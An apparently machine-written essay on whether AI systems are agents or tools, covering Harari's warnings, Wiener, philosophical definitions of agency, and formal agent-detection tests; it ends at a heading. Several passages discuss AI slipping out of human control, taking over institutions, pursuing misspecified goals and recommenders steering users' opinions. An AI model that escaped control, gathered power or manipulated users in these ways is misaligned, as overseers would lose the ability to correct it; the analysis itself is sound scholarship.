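# Artificial Systems as Agents: How Machines Could Move from Tools to Actors in Society

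## The claim that machines are turning from tools into agents

For most of the history of technology, people could assume that machines were tools that helped carry out what a person had decided to do. Some writers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) has changed this. They say certain computer systems choose their own actions, and so play a part in prices, beliefs, public decisions and law that only people and their organisations used to play. Others answer that the people and firms behind the systems still make every decision that matters. The dispute bears on important questions, including who is responsible for the harm a system does and whether anyone could stop it.

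Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, is the best-known advocate of the idea that AI has stopped being a tool. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife. A person chooses whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but Harari described AI as "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

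Harari has since repeated the point with small changes. In July, in an interview with El País, he came close to defining both terms (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). He said that a tool may be very dangerous but is under its user's full control and makes no decisions, while an agent makes decisions. Nuclear energy does not decide whether to power a city or destroy one, he said, but an AI weapon on a drone could decide which of two buildings to hit. In October, on stage in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, he again called AIs "agents, not tools", and told the audience that, for the moment, "we are still in control" (The Nerve, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*).

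His wording has changed. In September 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported on a talk he gave in London, he still described AI as "the first tool in history" with powers of a new kind. While promoting his next book, *Nexus*, he told Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that AI is not a tool, and he has maintained that since.

### Decisions, inventions and words

Harari separates agency from automation, and his standard example is a coffee machine. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing, Harari (2025) says that a machine that makes an espresso when somebody presses a button is not AI, because it runs by itself but follows a procedure that an engineer wrote in advance. In his view, the machine would be AI if it used weeks of observing its owner and data on many other people to predict that the owner would want an espresso, and had the cup ready before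 anyone pressed a button, because it would have learned something and made a decision. He would consider it AI beyond doubt if it offered a drink of its own invention the next day.

The machine in the example need not be aware of anything, and Harari said in his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford (abridged in Chinese as Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲*, 2026) that an agent need not be conscious. In his view, it has to decide and invent for itself, and it should be able to learn things its makers do not know and change in ways they could not foresee. He told Gardels that a system whose every action people could anticipate would not be AI, so he uses the term much more narrowly than usual.

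He thinks such systems already make important decisions, such as those on bank loans, job applications, and university admissions and grades. His main historical case is the software that selects what users see on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. The companies set it the task of increasing the time people spend on the site. It began selecting material that stirs hatred, fear and greed because such material keeps people watching, though he says nobody at the companies had asked for this.

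Harari's evidence that machines can invent comes from Go, a board game in which two players try to surround territory. Experts long believed that no computer would beat the best humans at it, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. CleanTechnica (2024), retelling Harari's account, picks out move 37 of the second game, of which DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that it "made no sense". DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then on games against itself, so it could learn moves that humans did not usually play. Harari is impressed that it won with strategies that had not occurred to anyone in thousands of years of play. He concedes that new ways to play a game, or new kinds of coffee, do not seem very important, but he expects the same capacity to produce financial strategies, weapons, currencies and even religions.

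Harari argues in the Tanner Lecture that every intelligence we know depends on its surroundings. He is answering the common objection that a game board is a tiny artificial world built by people, and that a program which excels there would be helpless in a jungle. Fish live in an ocean they did not make, and a human being set down on Mars would do about as well as a chess program in the jungle. People have spent millennia filling their own surroundings with records, forms and rules. Harari gave Gardels the example of a corporate tax lawyer, who is weaker than any lion on the savannah but has more power inside the American legal system than all the lions in the world.

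Harari holds that humans rule the planet because they can cooperate with strangers by the million, and that they do this through words, such as laws, contracts and scripture. He includes money because he regards it as another device for building trust between strangers. Neely (2026) repeats his example of a banker who could not use an axe but can clear a forest by writing documents and moving them through the financial system, in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, a summary of a talk in Milan. Machines now produce words too. In an earlier lecture, which The Singju Post transcribed, Harari called command of language "the master key" to institutions "from banks to temples".

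At Davos he concluded that AI will take over whatever consists of words, including the legal system, books and religion. Part of his argument, which he made at Oxford, is that a machine can remember every law or every transaction of a bank, which no lawyer or accountant can do. He dwells on Judaism because it gives people authority for their learning in books, and no person can read and remember all the Jewish books. He says that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. But people who watch themselves think also notice pain, fear and love, and he sees no evidence so far that AIs feel anything.

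The takeover he has in mind would come from "AI bureaucrats" inside banks, armies and hospitals. He told Gardels that people should worry about these, and that a robot rebellion like those in films is nowhere in sight. He also asks leaders whether they will recognise AIs as legal persons, and warns that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one. Others, such as Anoush Margaryan of Copenhagen Business School, reply that AI is still a tool and that the danger is depending on it too much.

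### Wiener and Winner

The worry is older than the systems Harari talks about. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), set out one version in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960. By then a program could already learn to play checkers better than the man who wrote it. Wiener argued that a machine of this sort will pursue the goal its makers gave it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. He compared this to the old tales in which a wish comes true literally and ruins the person who made it. A machine that learns to win war games on points might choose a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country wanted to protect. The machine also works so much faster than its operators that they may notice the mismatch between the two goals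 too late to step in.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, raised a similar worry in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but he argued that technology can slip out of human direction even if machines never pursue goals or decide anything. In his account, societies adopt one technique after another, each for a sensible reason, and the combined result is a condition that nobody chose. Winner called this technological drift. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have, as when an office comes to value whatever its machines can count.

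### The basic terms

Writers on this subject use the same few words in different senses, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

A tool is something whose user decides how it is used and for what purpose. A person holding a hammer can use it to drive a nail or break a window. An agent is a system that chooses its actions according to how well they serve some goal. For example, a cat that wants to get into the kitchen tries the door and, if the door is shut, goes around to the window. Accounts differ on what else a system needs to be an agent.

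In law and commerce, "agent" also means someone who acts on behalf of another person or organisation, called the principal. When a family sells its house through an estate agent, the family is the principal. An AI system can have a principal too, such as a traveller who asks it to book a flight.

An actor is an entity whose outputs others must treat as decisions and adjust to, whatever goes on inside it. When a bank turns down a couple's mortgage application, the couple look for a cheaper house whether a clerk, a committee or a formula made the decision.

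A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings engineers adjust using examples. They train the model to continue text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT runs on such models. If someone types the first half of a letter of complaint, the model produces the rest. When software runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model selects, such as opening a web page or sending an e-mail, the industry calls the combination an AI agent. The name leaves open whether the combination is an agent in the sense that the cat is.

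Control is the practical ability of people to stop, redirect or replace a system. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can control the learner's car. Comprehension is the ability to explain and predict what a system does well enough to judge it. A mechanic comprehends a car in this sense when he hears a rattle, identifies the loose part and knows whether the car will get home. People often have one ability without the other. For example, most drivers can stop a car without being able to explain how its engine works, and weather forecasters can explain storms that they cannot stop.

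### Four claims in one

In July, Harari defined a tool by the control people have over it and an agent by the decisions it makes. By these definitions, something can be neither a tool nor an agent, or it can be both. A lorry rolling downhill without brakes is outside anyone's control and decides nothing, while a guide dog will refuse an order to step into traffic even though its owner still holds the harness. In October, Harari likewise called AIs agents and added that people still control them. In May, in a New York Times interview that Astrid reposted, he had conflated making decisions with being beyond control, calling AI "unpredictable and uncontrollable".

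"An agent, not a tool" therefore stands for at least four claims:

- The system selects its own actions. The knife that chooses between salad and murder illustrates this, and so does the coffee machine that brews a cup before anyone asks. The claim is false of a system that only carries out choices its makers or users have already made.
- Others must adjust to it. Harari's AI bankers and judges belong here. Neely, who finds more elegance than evidence in Harari's forecasts, accepts a modest version: once an organisation connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system holds institutional power whether or not anyone calls it an agent.
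- People cannot control it. At Davos Harari told the story, which he called part myth and part history, of the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that their employers were weak and disunited, and took the country. He also doubts that anyone could pull the plug on AI once it works inside every army, hospital and school.
- People cannot understand it. Harari's image is a horse that sees a few gold coins change hands when its owner sells it and cannot grasp the idea of money. In ten years, he suggested, people may stand in the same relation to a financial system that AIs have built.

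Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Rivals, staff and governments adjust to what Google's parent company, Alphabet, does, but Harari points out that human executives and shareholders make its decisions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought products they did not understand, even though people had designed them. A chess program selects moves that its programmers often cannot explain, but anyone can switch it off. If Winner was right, whole technologies have escaped control even though they do not select anything.

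The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Judging whether a system selects its actions requires evidence about how it works and behaves. Whether others must adjust to it depends largely on its position in a bank, a court or a market. Control and comprehension depend as much on people as on the machine. Control depends partly on what means people have kept for stopping it, and comprehension partly on how much they have tried to learn about it. The following sections test the four claims one by one.

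## What philosophers require of an agent

Most philosophers require more of an agent than the ability to select actions, which both chess programs and cats have. They disagree about what else is required, so a machine can be an agent on one account but not on another.

### Acting for a reason

Most philosophical work on agency starts from G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In the standard view that grew out of them, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and its beliefs and desires cause and explain its actions.

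Anscombe argued that people can give a reason for the things they do intentionally, but not for the things they merely bring about. In her example, a man pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned. He can explain that he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to kill the people inside. His arm also throws a shadow on the rocks nearby, but if someone asked him why he was doing that, he would say he had not noticed.

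Davidson added the claim, which Anscombe rejected, that reasons are causes. For him a reason consists of a desire and a belief that the action will serve it. Suppose a woman wants fresh air and wants to call to a friend in the street, and she knows that opening the window would allow both. She might open it only to call to her friend. She would then have two reasons but act on one, and Davidson thought the difference had to be that only the reason she acted on caused her to open the window.

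Davidson also saw that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. In his example, a climber who is holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Davidson concluded that the belief and desire must cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that creatures without language have no beliefs at all, so the cat would not be an agent by his account.

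Applying the standard view to a machine means asking whether anything in it functions as beliefs and desires. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. He thinks many AI systems have both. Sceptics object that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, which suggests that the answers don't come from a stable belief.

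List takes his reply from Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that representing the world accurately would help a model predict text, so training might produce such representations as a by-product. Whether it has done so is then largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found signals inside language models that track where places are and when events happened, even when they reworded the prompt. This is fair evidence for something like beliefs but much weaker evidence for desires, because a system can represent the world without being disposed to pursue any goal.

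### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed to judge a system by how well people can predict it. An engineer can predict an alarm clock from its circuits, and its owner can predict from its design that it will ring at seven because she set it for seven. Someone playing chess against a computer instead assumes that it has the goal of winning and registers where the pieces stand, so she expects it to make a good move. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. In a definition that List quotes, an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance.

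Dennett thought that the beliefs an observer attributes to an agent reflect real patterns in its behavior rather than only the observer's imagination. He imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle on Earth. They could foresee how a broker's fingers would move as she typed an order for shares. But unless they took the intentional stance, they would not see that she could have placed the same order by telephone, with quite different movements.

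List prefers to treat the stance as evidence of agency. A driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but it is not the ability itself. Similarly, if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, that is a reason to think it is one. List also answers the complaint that a computer is "only" running an algorithm. A person is also a collection of cells, yet nobody explains a vote by listing which neurons fired. Both descriptions can be true, and the one in terms of goals is often more useful.

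People may take the intentional stance too readily. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, warn that companies have commercial reasons to build products that exploit people's sense of who is an agent, and that common sense will offer little protection. But Dennett's standard requires more than a feeling that somebody is there, because the predictions made by taking the stance have to come true. Computer scientists have since formalized the idea mathematically.

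### Firms and states

Organisations may count as agents if an agent does not need a mind like a person's. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that many do. They define an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has motives for changing them, and acts on those representations and motives together. Their first example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A company can meet the same definition if its members have procedures for forming common judgements and aims and for acting on them.

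List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to argue that a company's judgements are not just the sum of its members' judgements. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory if, and only if, the site is safe and the factory would be profitable.

| | Is the site safe? | Would it pay? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

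The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board could avoid this by voting only on safety and profit and letting those votes determine the decision, but it would then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent results if it must accept every combination of consistent views, give each member the same weight and treat every question alike. They concluded that to be rational, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so its attitudes are not simply the sum of theirs.

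Manuel Velasquez, an American business ethicist, objected that only the members act. In his view, whoever is responsible for an act must have formed the intention and carried it out by moving their own body. A company has no body except those of its members, and each member's mind moves that member's body. The directors choose to follow the voting rule, and the builders choose to pour the concrete. He considered talk of the company's intention a figure of speech.

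The two sides are partly answering different questions. List and Pettit can grant that people perform all the physical actions and still hold that the company's procedures explain why the factory was built. Velasquez is mainly concerned with who should be blamed. The law treats companies as persons for its own purposes, whichever side is right.

List and Pettit's definition readily covers machines, and List himself drew the parallel between groups and machines in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021). Velasquez's objection is harder to apply to machines. A company's decision always takes effect through an employee who could have refused to carry it out, but when a program sends a payment by itself, no employee has that chance. Velasquez's supporters would have to attribute the payment to the programmers or users, who may not have known it was going out.

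### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out to define agents without mentioning mental states. They describe a system by its states and by the rules that take it from one state to the next, and they ask for three properties:

- Interactivity: the system changes state in response to a stimulus, like a door that opens when someone approaches.
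- Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus, as a clock does.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules themselves, as a spam filter does when it learns from its user's corrections.

Suppose the next state is *f*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the present state and *x* is the input. Interactivity means that *x* affects the next state. Autonomy means that *s* can change without input, and adaptability means that *f* can change.

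Floridi and Sanders add that a system has these properties only at a "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of what to observe. An example is a machine that the British computer scientist Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator drew a bead to choose a move, then added beads to the boxes used in a won game and removed them after a lost one. Someone who saw only the moves would conclude that the machine was changing how it played, so for that observer *f* changes. Someone who counted the beads would treat them as part of the machine's state and see that *f* stayed the same throughout.

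*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) distinguishes computers from people on the grounds that a system that looks like an agent to a user may not look like one to its designer, who can see the code. If it does not, the designer cannot escape responsibility by pointing to what the user sees.

After the launch of ChatGPT, Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that engineers had separated successful action from intelligence. A sea wave has effects, he wrote, but it cannot learn to have different or better ones. A language model can, though in his view it understands nothing and works only on the form of the text. He based this partly on the failures of early 2023 chatbots at simple logic and arithmetic. The best models no longer fail this way, but he could still say that better results do not amount to understanding. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*,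 points out that the answer probably depends on how one defines intelligence.

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disagrees with Floridi on both counts. She does not accept that such systems lack intelligence, and she questions whether they are agents. She would keep the word for systems that things can be "up to", which brings it closer to its use in the philosophy of action.

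### The octopus's tentacle

This definition may be too broad. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacle satisfies it, though hardly anyone would call a tentacle an agent. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles, and a severed one keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the tentacle has to bend at the right point, and its own nerves determine where. The tentacle therefore responds to stimuli, moves without direction from the brain and adjusts its movements to the task.

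Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle is not an agent because it lacks "functional unity". An observer can describe its movement as fetching only because the rest of the octopus is there, with a mouth for the food to reach. The same movement by a severed tentacle might be only a twitch. An agent has to both generate and pursue its goals. The tentacle only pursues them, and the brain by itself may only generate them, so neither is an agent. He thinks AI systems are in the tentacle's position. For example, a self-driving car's software is driving only because somebody wants to go somewhere.

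Floridi and Sanders could accept that the tentacle is an agent at the level of abstraction where one observes only the tentacle. They could also dispute that the tentacle is adaptable. It stores patterns of movement, but Figà-Talamanca acknowledges that the octopus keeps what it learns about objects in its central brain, so it is doubtful that the tentacle changes its own rules, as adaptability requires.

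He considers two more replies himself. The first is that "artificial agent" names a special kind of agent. He answers that a new kind of thing deserves a new word, and suggests "scaffold", meaning a part of the environment that people build and use to support what they do. The second is that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of sailing the ship, though sailors are certainly agents. He answers that an observer can recognise a sailor's individual actions as purposeful without knowing the whole practice, and that this is not true of a compass.

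That answer worked better for the software he had in mind than for current coding agents, which write and test programs. Someone watching an agent run a test, read the error, change a line and run the test again could tell what it was trying to achieve without meeting its user. In this respect the agent resembles the sailor. Only one part of the objection remains, which is that a person gave the agent its goal.

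### Having something at stake

Enactivists hold that minds grow out of what living bodies do to stay alive, so the source of an agent's goals is central for them. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues gave three conditions that even the simplest agent must meet, and a bacterium meets them all. It builds and repairs its own membrane, so its activity marks it off from its surroundings (individuality). It swims towards sugar under its own power rather than only drifting like a grain of sand (interactional asymmetry). Sugar is good for it because it would die without food, so its standard of success comes from the bacterium itself (normativity).

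Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply these conditions to language models. A model fails individuality because its own activity did not produce it and does not directly affect it, since answering a question after training leaves the network unchanged. It fails normativity because its goals come from the engineers who choose what to train it for and the user who supplies the task. It partly fails asymmetry because prompts start and steer it. Barandiaran and Almendros call a model like ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs.

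They also considered models with added memory, planning and tools, and reported that these scored far below people on tests of practical tasks. Such systems have improved a great deal since, but the argument does not depend on their scores. Memory and tools can help a model sustain an exchange with its environment, which is relevant to asymmetry, but they do not give it a body to maintain or anything to lose.

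This counts against machines only if one accepts the conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that if thinking means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Normativity may also be a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of AI systems' final goals, while the systems work out the smaller goals along the way. They see nothing in the idea of agency that requires final goals to come from outside, and natural agents revise theirs.

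### Dung's five dimensions

Symons and Abumusab think the search for a single line between agents and everything else gets in the way, and that it is better to study degrees and aspects of agency. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), offers a detailed scheme for doing so. He describes each system by an agency profile, which is its level on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimum, a system seeks or maintains some state in many situations and despite disturbances. A bacterium does this and a pocket calculator does not. At a high level, it works out what each action would lead to and how valuable that would be, and picks the action with the highest expected value.
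- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system starts its own behaviour. A highly autonomous one also relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy. A system has none if a person must carry out everything it proposes, and a little if it acts under a person's supervision. It has a lot if it acts successfully on the physical world without help.
- Planning. The minimum is to have learned that some things are worth doing because they make others possible later. Higher levels involve longer plans.
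- Intentionality. The system acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

Psychologists test for high-level goal-directedness in animals by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then making that food unpleasant to it. A rat that acts on the value of the outcome presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. In symbols, the first rat chooses the action *a* with the highest sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*, where *P* is the probability of an outcome given the action and *V* is its value. The habitual rat has learned only a value for pressing the lever.

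Dung treats goal-directedness as basic, because a robot that moved at random would have effects but no agency. The other four dimensions can vary independently, so one system is more of an agent than another, without qualification, only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dung accepts the odd consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy.

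### A filter, a chatbot and a coding agent

A bank's fraud filter, trained on past payments, scores each new card payment and blocks those with high scores. It may do this well, but it does not seek or maintain any state. If thieves change their methods, it goes on scoring as before. On Dung's account, the filter, like the calculator, has zero goal-directedness and is therefore not an agent. Yet it can leave a customer unable to pay for dinner without any employee being involved. A version that kept adjusting its own threshold to hold losses down would have a minimal goal.

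A chatbot that only answers questions does better. Dung says large language models are easiest to predict if we attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately, so the chatbot has minimal goal-directedness. It scores zero on autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt, and zero on efficacy, because it only produces text. It may be able to plan a little if its makers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and so teaches it to take steps whose benefits come later. Its intentionality is uncertain, because it can discuss reasons fluently even if those reasons did not produce its answer.

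A coding agent that receives a report of a fault in a program finds the relevant files, makes a change, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. This is goal-directed behaviour in the face of disturbances. One could adapt the rat experiment by telling the agent halfway through that nobody wants the repair any more and watching whether it stops. The agent also plans over many steps. Its autonomy is mixed, since a person or a timer usually starts it, but it then carries on without further prompts. Its efficacy depends on its permissions. If it can install its changes on a working system, it affects the world with no person in between, though Dung's scale does not fit software very well because it reserves the top level for physical action. The agent can also write out a plan, criticise it and change it. Dung counts such explicit reasoning as evidence of intentionality, along with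 what researchers find when they track a system's internal representations.

Some of Dung's remarks about language models predate systems like this. He wrote that ChatGPT acts only when prompted, that language models only output text and so cannot intervene in the world, and that they are in a sense "mere tools". He made the point about intervention only for unaugmented models, and it is still true of them. He also took a chatbot's inability to carry knowledge between conversations as a sign that it could not plan far ahead, but developers have since given many systems a memory. The scheme still applies, because these changes only move a system along the same dimensions.

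### Profiles for regulators

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, built a similar scheme for people who decide how closely to supervise a system. They keep autonomy and efficacy, replace planning with the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and add generality. They leave out intentionality because they do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's. They rate each dimension from 0 to 5.

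| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends entirely on its principal | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does several tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Small effects through people, or moderate ones in a simulation | One goal, through a more complex sequence | A family of related tasks |
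| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal makes the critical choices | Small physical effects, moderate ones through people, or full command of a simulation | Splits a goal into parts | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Moderate physical effects, or very large ones through people | Balances many difficult parts | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Needs no oversight | Can reshape its physical surroundings | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

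They score AlphaGo 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. In the same order, a Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, and Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. They stress that a profile describes a system as people have set it up, so new tools or a new setting can change the profile even if the underlying model stays the same.

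ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy score depends on how efficacy is defined. Dung gives a plain chatbot no efficacy because a person has to act on what it writes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy score of 2 because it influences what people think and decide. Their scoring is more useful to a regulator worried about persuasion, while Dung's is more useful to one who wants to know whether a person could still refuse to act on what the chatbot writes.

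### What turns on the choice, and whether consciousness is needed

Two people can know the same facts about a coding agent and still disagree about whether it is an agent. A follower of Dennett will count it as an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. An enactivist will deny that it is one, however well it performs. Someone who holds the standard view has to look inside it for beliefs and desires that produce its behaviour in the right way.

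The choice of definition also affects what follows from calling something an agent. The legal scholar Laukyte counts anything rational and interactive as an agent, and derives responsibility and personhood from that. Floridi and Sanders separate agency from responsibility, so a program could do wrong without being to blame for it. On their account, calling a program an agent does not determine who should pay for the damage.

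A system that fails a demanding definition of agency may still be unsafe. Dung argues that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all bear on whether an AI system could gather power against people's wishes, but that the relevance of intentionality is unclear. A system with no body to maintain could score highly on the first four. Intentionality may matter more to whether people owe the system anything, since some philosophers think that a being's interests count morally if it can reflect on and endorse them. The more common view is that moral status depends on being able to feel.

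None of Dung's dimensions includes consciousness, and Harari also says that an agent need not be conscious. Some philosophers disagree, and Dung admits that his position on acting for reasons is controversial. He leaves open whether an unconscious system could reach the highest level on every dimension. He keeps consciousness out of the definition for a practical reason: there is no agreed way to detect it, so if agency required it, every claim about agency would be as uncertain as claims about consciousness. People would also still need another word for the difference between the coding agent and the fraud filter, which they can observe without knowing whether either system feels anything.

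## Formal tests that separate agents from devices

Dennett let the observer judge whether a system is easier to predict by treating it as having goals. Computer scientists have since tried to replace that judgement with calculations and experiments. These give definite answers, but each answer depends on assumptions that somebody has to choose.

### Two ways to predict the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. A device is described by a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Describing the system as an agent means naming a goal and assuming that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. An observer can describe anything either way, so the better description is the one that predicts the behaviour more accurately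 without being much more complicated.

A falling stone is a device by this standard. Supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, and physics explains that directly. A thermostat is on the borderline, because the rule "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is just to win at Go, while its description as a device is a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

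Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, assign to what the system did, and let *A* be the same figure for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. That still allows about 280 trillion rules, so any single rule that fits the path gets very little weight. Modelled as an agent, the triangle was trying to reach one particular balloon of the four and could make mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of *D* and *A*, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

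| Path | Device | Agent | Better described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

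For the path to the magenta balloon, the two figures differ by 6.85. The path is therefore about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.999. Neither kind of description predicts random movement well, though the device descriptions do slightly better.

The verdict also depends on what the observer assumes. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called it a device, because the device's figure of 64.49 was lower than the agent's 92.14. When the researchers allowed for an occasional change of goal, the agent's figure fell to 30.30 and the triangle was classed as an agent. They accept this consequence, and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects what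 the observer knows and assumes.

### The rock in the pipe

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as much as anything could, but it is not trying to do so. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue against tests that consider only what a system actually does, since such tests may mistake a lucky fit for the pursuit of a goal. They also point out that when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, there is too little behaviour for a description in terms of goals to have any advantage.

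Orseau and colleagues could reply that "stay put" is a very simple rule, so their formula would probably classify this rock correctly. But more complicated cases remain difficult. A machine might contain a long table of moves that somebody copied from a champion's games. As long as conditions stay the same, it will behave like a player who wants to win, and watching it for longer will not reveal the difference.

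Changing the conditions might separate agents from devices. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, if its actions had different effects.

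### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it aims with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

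*P*(cheese | aims right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Aiming left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should aim right. Now suppose the experimenters change *q* to 0.1. Aiming right then succeeds with probability 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 and aiming left with probability 0.70, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will aim left. It should also aim left if *q* stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because it will then usually end up on the side it did not aim for.

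The test works only if the mouse knows about the change. If somebody secretly moved the cheese just once, even a very hungry mouse would go the wrong way. The experimenters have to keep the new arrangement in place for many trials, so that the mouse can learn it, before they observe which way it goes.

Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from the means it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenters hand out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this will stop adjusting to the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

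Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind correctly identify the decisions in a system and the goals they serve. The agents must always choose what is best for them, and the experimenters must be able to alter every relevant cause and effect in ways the agents can learn about. Experimenters can realistically do this in a software simulation, but rarely in a bank or a hospital. The method also wrongly counts two agents with exactly the same goal, such as a person and a robot, as a single agent.

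The definition can still expose influence that a designer has overlooked. Some researchers worried that recommender systems might push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that changing users' opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers build it from records of past users, those records already reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, the predicted clicks would have been different, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the system is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

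### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

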